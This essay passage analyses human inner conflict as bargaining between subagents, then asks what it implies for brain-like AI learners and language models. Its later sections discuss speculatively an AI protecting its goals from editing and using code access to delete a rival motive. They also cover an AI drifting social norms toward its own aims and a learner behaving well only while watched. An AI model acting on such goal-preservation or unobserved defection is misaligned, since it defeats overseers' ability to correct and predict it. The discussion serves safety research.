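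Whichever way the draw goes, a single utility function fits their later choices. If David loses his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy can share the highest utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works wherever a committee prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. If so, only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because the members of any other committee could gain by signing another contract.

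The lottery's benefit depends on correct forecasts. If David and John in fact start with mushroom only 10% of the time, a probability of 1/4 gives David 2.775, slightly less than the 2.8 he would have had without signing.

A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to enforce the result, because the lottery benefits both John and David only until they know who has won. If David loses his veto, he can expect 2.2 and would do better to abandon the contract and go back to 2.6. If he keeps it, they always end up with anchovy, and John, who gets 1, would rather go back to 1.2.

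### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Thornley denies that gaps in an agent's preferences have to leave it worse off. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg trades it for the wedding album, then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. He has paid for something he could have kept, but his preferences did not force him to. He could have followed a policy of never settling for anything worse than an option he has already turned down. After trading away the egg, he would then refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. This policy never requires him to act against a preference, because he has none between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

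Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or lose out. The theorems people cite are about other things. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, but their theorem isn't about losses.

Gustafsson thinks that a policy like Thornley's is irrational. Once the owner has given up the egg, having it for free is no longer possible, and Gustafsson holds that only the options still open to him should matter. On that assumption, a dealer can exploit him by announcing four offers in advance, to be made in order until he accepts one:

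1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which he might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving him with the album minus a dollar, and cannot lead to anything he prefers to the album, so he would accept the third. He might accept or refuse the second, since he has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2. Refusing the first therefore risks a loss of $2, and cannot lead to anything he prefers to the egg minus $1. So he accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, although he could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

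Thornley's policy defeats this pump as well. An owner who turned down the album when it was free at the third offer will not pay a dollar for it at the fourth, so he has no reason to take precautions earlier. People can let past refusals count in this way, whether or not it is rational to do so.

Wentworth and Lorell's committee also misses gains, because it cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni. Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this too, by comparing whole plans and following one that no other available plan beats. If the agent foresees that it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it makes both exchanges.

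Petersen argues that picking a plan does not make such an agent's preferences complete, even if it then behaves as if they were. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it prefers hay, since it might choose the water another day. Repeated choices can fill some gaps in the agent's preferences if it keeps meeting options it had never thought of, but Petersen proves that some gaps always remain.

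These replies concern a single agent with gaps in its preferences, which need not contain subagents who could sign a contract. Subagents who saw that a contract would benefit them both would still have a reason to sign it. The replies also assume that the agent remembers what it has turned down and keeps to its plans, which an akratic person does not reliably do.

### Reasons to lie

Members who would gain from a contract may still fail to agree on one. When David and John start with mushroom 20% of the time, both gain from the lottery as long as David's chance of losing his veto is between 1/8 and 1/2. David wants that chance to be near 1/8, and John wants it near 1/2. If neither can check the other's utilities, David has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni, and John has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of anchovy.

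In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that buyers and sellers cannot always overcome this problem. They assumed that each side knows only its own valuation, that either side's valuation may be higher, that both can walk away and that no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. Even the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least £25 higher, and on average the two sides miss about 16% of the possible gains.

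This weakens Wentworth and Lorell's argument less than one might expect. A probability of exactly 1/4 replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so David and John both gain, however strong their tastes are. They only need to know how each of them ranks the pizzas and what offers to expect. They could still end up with nothing if one of them holds out for better terms.

### Weighted sums and coalitions

If David and John do merge into one maximizer, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 limits what it can be like. He assumed that each member and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs,

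U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c,

where the w's are fixed weights and c is a constant.

With a weight of 1/2 each, pepperoni scores 2.5, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1.5, which is the ranking in the first contract. The lottery is harder to reproduce. If David's weight is less than 2/3, the merged agent always exchanges anchovy for pepperoni. In the lopsided case this gives David at most 2.2, so he would have done better not to merge. Above 2/3, the merged agent always ends up with anchovy, and John would have done better not to merge. At exactly 2/3, pepperoni and anchovy tie, so the merged agent is willing to keep to a probability of 1/4 but doesn't prefer it to any other.

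The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point in 2025 with the example of Alice and Bob, who each get the same benefit from every extra piece of cake. If they merge, the resulting maximizer will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who gets it. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. They might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that. They also have to trust each other's reports of their utilities.

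Ngo therefore expects realistic agents to agree on procedures that they can trust. For example, if Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, neither has to believe anything the other says. Ngo suggests also thinking of a single agent as a coalition of subagents that might bet on what is true, bid for control of plans and vote on values. He calls these ideas vague and tentative and wants to develop a more rigorous version.

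Critics replied that maximizers can do better with cake than Ngo allows. Suppose that on half of all days a kitchen can bake either 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, and on the other days either 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob. If they share the kitchen equally every day, each gets an average of 5.5 cakes. A merged agent that weights them equally always bakes for whoever can have 12, so each gets an average of 6. And if people enjoy each extra piece less than the one before, as they usually do, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities will often mean giving some cake to both. More generally, when lotteries are possible, any deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum, so ideal bargainers would end up maximizing one too.

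Ngo answered that real bargainers often could not safely merge into one maximizer. A married couple could make all their decisions consistent by letting one partner decide everything while considering the other's wishes. But the other partner would be unwise to agree, because the one in charge might stop considering their wishes. So each partner keeps some power, even though their decisions will sometimes conflict.

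This reply is good for couples and countries but applies less clearly within one person. Another critic pointed out that the parts of a single body survive and reproduce together or not at all. Natural selection therefore favours cooperation among them much more strongly than cooperation between two people.

### Could a person's parts keep a contract?

The parts of a person share a fate, so they can gain from a contract, but they may still break it. Ngo had already asked in *Coalitional agency* (2024) what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement. Later versions of an agent may know more than earlier ones and have to give up a lot to keep the old commitments. He suggests that they might keep them anyway, because someone who breaks his past self's promises has little reason to expect his future self to keep the promises he makes now. This resembles Ainslie's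 account of bargaining between successive selves.

Ngo says that he respects the wishes of his younger selves, and that this usually requires little sacrifice because he is smarter and has more resources than they had. Respecting an earlier self's wishes is harder under temptation. The man who wants to catch a train could easily make his promise the night before, but he has to keep it when doing so is hardest.

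People can sometimes pay an outsider to enforce agreements between their conflicting parts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that when a contract would benefit everyone involved, an outsider can earn money by arranging it. A bank may do this for its customers' present and future selves when it offers savings accounts with restricted access. They also suggest that evolution could complete the preferences of a creature that does not look ahead. If so, the parts of a person could fit together without having bargained. But evolution can only have settled trade-offs that our ancestors faced often, which may include the one between warmth and food but not the one between staying warm and catching a train.

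It is less clear whether a person's parts can hide anything from one another. They share a body and much of its memory, so one part can hardly keep tiredness secret from another. But the man in bed can't measure exactly how tired he is, and he may feel too ill to travel at 6.45 and perfectly well by eight. If a part of him exaggerates to get better terms, he should report more tiredness when his answer decides whether he may lie in than when it doesn't, even though his reaction times are the same. This wouldn't by itself show that he has separate parts, because a unified person looking for an excuse might do the same.

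The parts may also forecast badly. A woman who resolves to give birth without anaesthesia, like those in Christensen-Szalanski's study, may be wrong about how labour will feel. Similarly, David can lose by signing if he is wrong about later offers.

### Akrasia as a failed contract

If a person's parts never agree and each has a veto, he will keep doing whatever he is already doing. This fits the man in bed quite well. One part vetoes getting up, but once he is on the platform, another would veto going home. Deadlock could also explain why people put off starting a task. It does not explain why a dieter orders cake or why a man who has just come off heroin goes out to find some, because a veto should have stopped them. A deadlock is also not akrasia, because the parts have not settled on a judgement for the person to act against.

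A broken contract is more like akrasia. The terms could serve as the person's judgement of what is best, and he would be akratic if one part of him ignored them while he still accepted them. But one part would have to take control without the others' consent, which Wentworth's committee does not allow. The man who pays to exchange his 50 for 100 and then pays again to change back does not behave like that committee, because any member who gained from the first exchange would veto the second.

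However, that man is a single agent with a single discount curve, so the apparent broken contract may never have been between two parties. It would be stronger evidence of two parties if one side stopped cooperating when the other broke its word. If a man's early weekdays and late Saturdays are a bargain between two parts of him, he should start missing his weekday trains after a Saturday when he chose to get up and work, but not after one when a fire alarm woke him at the same hour. Ainslie's theory doesn't predict this, because choosing to get up on Saturday is one more precedent for getting up on Monday.

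## What human conflict implies for brain-like learners

People often fail to act like unified maximizers, whether or not parts of them strike bargains. Since the human brain is also the most flexible learner that evolution has produced, its conflicts may be a preview of what machines that learned in the same way would be like. The inference has three premises:

1. Conflict within people comes from how the brain learns, not from error or noise.
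2. A brain-like learner, meaning a system that learns from experience under several built-in drives, would share the features that cause the conflict.
3. Greater ability or self-reflection would not remove it.

The conclusion is that an advanced brain-like learner would be a coalition of subagents and not a unified maximizer.

This goes too far even if all three premises are true, because conflict need not involve subagents. A dieter who weighs taste against health differently in the morning and at lunch has no opposing parts. The premises support only the weaker claim that such a learner's choices would fit no single ranking. Concluding that the learner is a coalition requires a further premise, that learning turns some motives into agents with their own objectives.

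### How built-in drives steer learning

Steven Byrnes has described such a learner in the most detail. He studies "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future AI that would use the algorithmic tricks that let people invent language, science and technology. In *Two subsystems*, he says that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the striatum, learns from scratch, so its early outputs are useless. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. Byrnes calls this part the steering subsystem because it sends the reward signals that guide the learning. A squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts and a person's for gaining status, so similar learning algorithms produce very different behavior.

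Another essay in the series, *Big picture of motivation*, explains how a thought leads to action. Suppose a child thinks of eating a sweet. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors, trained by her experience, each estimate one thing that the hardwired circuits respond to, such as a sweet taste or pain. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own information, such as how hungry she is, and returns a single signal called valence, which determines whether her brain keeps the thought.

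One predictor estimates the valence itself, and the steering subsystem can accept or override that estimate. Byrnes's example is an experiment in which rats had learned to avoid a signal for an extremely salty taste. When their bodies ran short of salt, they approached the signal without any trial and error. On his account, the learned estimate was still negative, but the steering subsystem overrode it because it detected the shortage and received a separate prediction of salt.

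Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis, but Byrnes presents it as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

Many drives therefore feed one signal, and Byrnes holds that noble and base desires both originate in those drives. Someone on hunger strike may say that her hunger comes from her body and her love of freedom from reason. Byrnes asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. He can ask the same question about any reason she gives, until she reaches something that simply feels good or bad. He adds that MuZero, a program that learns games by reinforcement, would never start fighting for justice if its reward were always zero. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes one likely source of noble aims, an innate drive to feel liked or admired by people one likes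 or admires.

The argument gives a good reason to think that every motive has an innate starting point, but it does not show that motives remain compatible afterwards, since motives with the same origin can still conflict. Byrnes defends the separate claim that all motives pass through one valence signal by showing how one signal could produce the feeling of inner conflict.

*Brainstem, neocortex, base motivations, honorable motivations* gives the example of a man who is thinking of going to the gym. Suppose the gym has a valence of −4 and being healthy has a valence of +5. The combined thought of going to the gym and thereby becoming healthy has a valence of +1, so he goes. When he is tired, the gym falls to −7 and the combined thought to −2, so he stays on the couch. But being healthy still has a valence of +5, so he keeps looking for a way to achieve it. He feels as if his reason were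 struggling against his body, although the same signal produced both his wish for health and his dislike of the gym.

Each time he pairs the two thoughts, health also becomes a little less attractive, because he learns to associate it with exhaustion. Byrnes thinks this is why nobody can get through 500 unpleasant tasks by telling himself each time that he is a person who keeps his commitments. If Byrnes is right, the value a person places on an aim changes as he uses it to motivate himself, which makes it hard to find a fixed ranking of his aims.

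The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that stimulants make it easier for him to do the noble thing, while alcohol and tiredness make it harder, which suggested to him that noble and base motives come from different places in the brain. Byrnes replied that tiredness strengthens the innate aversion to concentration and that stimulants weaken it. One could test these explanations on plans that are demanding but ignoble. If stimulants only make concentration less unpleasant, they should help a student carry out an elaborate plan to cheat on an exam. If they strengthen a separate source of noble motives, they should make the student less likely to try it.

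### Motives that belong to situations

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give more weight to the lasting effects of past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was working, describes values as influences on decisions, activated by particular situations, which Pope and Turner call shards. When someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, a later review of the idea, repeats their example of a baby who likes juice. She learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to work out where it might be. A motive can therefore begin almost as a reflex and later involve planning.

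The review adds a modest form of the second premise, that the same might be true of AI because AI systems often learn by reinforcement too.

Pope and Turner guess that even advanced shards share one model of the world, and they do not treat shards as separate people inside the mind. A reader replied that different memories lie in different networks, that each network could count as a miniature model, and that people who are upset recall bad things more easily. But favouring an action does not make a network of memories a subagent, because the network need not plan against anything. Turner also expects shards to strengthen themselves, as when a taste for bananas leads to more bananas and so to more reward. This requires no more foresight than the excuses in Ainslie's theory, which persist because they work.

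Turner guesses that, in the long run, the shards a person endorses will reach agreements with one another and arrive at a single utility function. If he is right, a learner could start out divided and still become a unified maximizer, and the inference's third premise would be false.

Critics think shard theory gives genes too small a role. People acquire some fears much more readily than others, and some sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else but never come to care about other people. The theory is also hard to test directly, because a person's shards should depend on her whole history of rewards. Its defenders suggest testing its assumptions instead, such as that the brain learns by reinforcement. But Byrnes also assumes this, so confirming it would not favour shards over his single valence signal.

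*Broad Picture of Human Values* tries to extend the theory to accommodate the idea that everyone wants the same thing at some deeply abstract level. In another proposed extension, a general-purpose planner gradually takes control from the shards, but a critic saw no reason why they should lose control.

### A learner that wants food and approval

An artificial animal could get one reward for eating when it is hungry and another for the approval of its keeper, Zoe. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes such an approval drive in people. It makes one person feel good when another seems pleased, and it is strongest when the two are paying attention to each other.

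Suppose an animal wants the last sandwich, but Zoe wants it too. Eating it is worth 8 to the animal if it is very hungry and 3 if it is only slightly hungry, and Zoe's annoyance subtracts 5. On Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem adds these values, so the animal eats the sandwich when it is very hungry (a total of 3) and leaves it when it is slightly hungry (a total of −2). At night, when Zoe is asleep, it may think only of the food and eat the sandwich in either case. Over the years, though, its wish for approval may develop into pride, so that it dislikes picturing itself as a thief even when nobody is watching. It will also discover plans that satisfy both desires, such as making two sandwiches. It ends up as one agent whose desires fit together better than before, though not perfectly.

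According to shard theory, years of meals have given the learner a food motive that the kitchen activates, and years of smiles have given it a friendly motive that Zoe's presence activates. Alone in the kitchen, it takes her sandwich, but at breakfast with her it gives her its own. As the learner begins to plan around these motives, the friendly one may lead it to store food in Zoe's room, where it will be less tempted to eat it. A rule might then settle the conflict, such as eating anything except what Zoe has put aside. That rule could remain a bargain between the two motives or become part of a single ranking.

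Both accounts allow the animal to behave differently in different rooms. An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by turning off the animal's hunger without giving it any new experience of food. If the steering subsystem reassesses every prospect, the animal should lose interest in the kitchen at once. If past meals have built a motive that no longer depends on hunger, the animal should keep going there until eating disappoints it. Both seem to happen in the brain. Rats that need salt change their behaviour immediately, while rats trained for a long time to press a lever keep pressing it for food they no longer want.

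### Is the conflict more than error?

Enke and colleagues found that error explains a good deal of human inconsistency about money, and many of Halevy's students kept to their plans. Error is a worse explanation for why people put off unpleasant work as it comes near, or why an addict craves a drug he knows he will not enjoy.

Byrnes gives a theoretical reason to expect learning itself to produce some inconsistency. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares a brain-like learner to an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. Suppose the agent values an event at 10, but the reward is −5 when it happens. The demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. It doesn't understand the world, so it can't check whether the change fits the agent's other desires. As a result, the agent can find the same plan attractive when it thinks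 about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way.

This blurs the contrast in the first premise, because such inconsistency is both a result of how the brain learns and a kind of error. An agent that had traced every consequence of a plan might value it equally under both descriptions, so the inconsistency need not be permanent even though it comes from learning.

Anyone relying on the premise also has to identify which feature of learning causes the conflict, since having several drives is not enough. The animal in Keramati and Gutkin's theory has many needs but one consistent goal. To be in conflict with itself, it would also need something like steep discount curves, or values that depend on what it is thinking about.

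### What designers could leave out

Programmers would choose a machine's drives, whereas people's drives came from evolution. Byrnes sorts possible drives into those that any general intelligence probably needs, such as curiosity, those that people happen to have, such as hunger and the social instincts, and those that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He thinks even curiosity may be necessary only early in training. A machine that already understands the world and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for information because it has learned that information helps.

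Designers could also choose how the machine discounts the future. Standard reinforcement learning methods discount exponentially, and exponential discounting at a single rate doesn't produce the preference reversals central to Ainslie's theory. If those reversals cause most human akrasia, a machine that discounted this way could avoid most of it while being brain-like in other respects.

Even a machine with one drive and a constant discount rate could acquire many desires. Byrnes points out that reward learning stops once the agent predicts its rewards correctly. A child who learns that sweets predict a certain reward goes on wanting sweets. If she later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, she does not automatically start wanting those signals, because the reward no longer surprises her. Later predictors tend not to replace the first good one, so what a learner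 wants depends partly on the order in which it discovered things. Having fewer drives would reduce the sources of conflict, but it would not guarantee that the learner ranks its desires consistently.

Some designers may want to keep the conflict between motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving a machine a drive for sympathy, which rewards it when people feel pleasure. He fears that this drive alone would produce a ruthless optimizer that strapped everyone to tables and gave them heroin. He would therefore add a drive for approval, which in people leads to pride in being honest and respect for what others want. He would leave out the matching drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. The approval drive would be a safety measure that holds back the sympathy drive, although nobody yet knows how to code it.

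People are also a poor sample for drawing conclusions about learners in general. They all have roughly the same brain, so studying more people adds little evidence about other designs. Rats and pigeons help somewhat, but they inherited much of their brains from ancestors they share with us. If every capable learner we know of has hunger, fear, a body and a short life, we cannot tell from observation alone which of these its conflicts depend on. Experimenters could test this in artificial learners by removing one feature at a time.

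### Would a more capable learner be less divided?

Byrnes expects thought to reduce inconsistency among a learner's desires to some extent. The learner may find plans that satisfy two desires at once, and incompatible desires may undermine each other until one fades. He says these processes could gradually make the learner's desires more coherent, but that this is "no sure thing".

A more capable learner can also pursue each of its desires more effectively. Byrnes imagines a machine that wants both to fill the universe with pleasure and to follow society's norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to do the former. But he also argues that the machine can use foresight to serve its desire to respect norms, so it might notice the drift and object to it. He concludes that the desire for pleasure could prevail, but not inevitably.

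He also argues that the sympathy drive must have a safe middle range. If the drive is strong enough, the machine will care only about pleasure, and if it is weak enough, the drive will have no effect. At some strength in between, it should matter without overriding everything else. This argument is less reassuring if the machine has become a unified maximizer. If each extra unit of resources always does the same amount of good for either aim, a machine that maximizes a weighted sum of the two will devote everything to one of them, as a merged Alice and Bob would with their cake. A tiny change in the weights can then switch it to the other. A middle range exists if returns diminish or if the two desires never merge.

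Self-reflection may also favor some desires over others. According to Byrnes, people associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others. Long-range plans and precommitments require such thoughts, so they tend to serve pride at the expense of hunger. A hunger striker who plans ahead, for example, will plan to continue the strike. A machine with no drive for approval would lack this bias, so human experience is little help in predicting which desire would win when the machine reflected on them, or whether either would.

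Unlike the man in bed, a machine might also be able to permanently weaken a competing desire. Byrnes sees nothing to prevent a brain-like learner from deciding to alter its own steering subsystem, as long as its current steering subsystem gives the idea a positive valence. But agents don't welcome every change to their desires. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. He expects that an agent with goals will, by default, protect them from editing. A machine might therefore use access to its own code either to make its desires consistent or to preserve them, inconsistencies included.

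Binding commitments would remove one obstacle to a contract between subagents. When David and John drew lots over pizza toppings, whoever lost had a reason to back out. A machine could hand the decision to a program that neither side could change afterwards. Both sides would still have to agree to this, and the power to edit the machine's code might make agreement harder to reach. A subagent that controlled the code for an hour could delete its rival instead of bargaining with it. Either a contract or a deletion would end the conflict, but they would leave the machine with different goals.

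### Do language models grow more consistent?

Existing AI systems offer a partial test of whether ability brings consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for circular preferences among three outcomes, like the professor's among his three posts. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

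Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices fit a single utility function better. The value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

Some of this consistency may come from the method. The experimenters asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent rather than inconsistent. They also treated decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. The experimenters did not test whether adding a dollar to one option would make the model prefer it, which would distinguish indifference from a gap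 in the model's preferences.

The results on delay matter most for a theory of akrasia. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after 1 to 60 months, it discounted the future along a curve very close to a hyperbola. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better as scale increased, and the exponential curve fitted worse. Larger models thus had fewer cycles in their preferences among outcomes but treated time more like Ainslie's subjects, so fewer cycles need not mean a more rational attitude to delay. The results don't show that the models' preferences reverse, because one option was always immediate and nobody asked the models again later.

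Byrnes thinks language models are weak evidence about brain-like learners because the two acquire their behaviour differently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a language model's skilful behaviour comes mostly from imitating text that people wrote. A person with no social instincts who sees someone join a queue learns only a fact about queues, and joins it only if she wants what is at the front. Most people also feel some wish to fit in, but on his account that wish comes from reward too. A language model in its first stage of training learns to produce whatever usually comes next, without needing a reward. To illustrate how much imitation contributes, he guesses that an untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof, that imitation might raise that to 0.1%, and that later reinforcement might raise it to 30%. On these guesses, imitation multiplies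 the chance by 10⁴⁷ and reinforcement multiplies it by 300.

Hyperbolic answers could therefore be imitations of human ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the larger models' values resembled one another, and they suspect that overlapping training text explains this. One would expect such a resemblance if the consistency came from the text rather than from each model's history of rewards. The comparison will become more informative as developers rely more on reinforcement, and Byrnes acknowledges that imitation may one day stop being the main source of such models' abilities. The models in this experiment are several generations old.

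### Predicting what such a learner will do

Suppose the artificial animal has left Zoe's food alone for a year, and she now gives it the key to a second kitchen that she never visits.

If the animal is a unified maximizer, its keepers can measure how much approval it will give up for a meal and predict what it will do when it has to choose between them. Because the same ranking governs its choices everywhere, they could predict much of its other behavior from a few well-chosen tests, but a mistake about the ranking would also carry over to other situations. If they thought it cared about Zoe when it actually wanted her approval, they would be wrong in every situation where she could not find out what it did.

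If it has one valuation but no consistent ranking, its behaviour will depend on what the new kitchen makes it think of. A photograph of Zoe on the wall might be enough to make it leave her lunch alone. Its keepers would have to test the same choice in different rooms, at different times and with different reminders, because they could infer little about its behaviour in one kitchen from a year of good behaviour in the other. They would do better if they could read its predictors to see which consequences it was considering. Byrnes favours an architecture with separate predictors partly because it might make a machine's motives easier to inspect and adjust.

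If the animal is a coalition of motives, its honesty may have been a bargain that lasted because both motives gained from it. The key changes what the food motive can get by breaking the rule, so the animal's behaviour might change suddenly even though neither motive's aim had changed. To predict this, its keepers would need to know what each motive aims for, what it gets from the bargain and what it could do without the other's agreement. The motive that sought Zoe's approval would also have a reason to help them keep the second kitchen locked.
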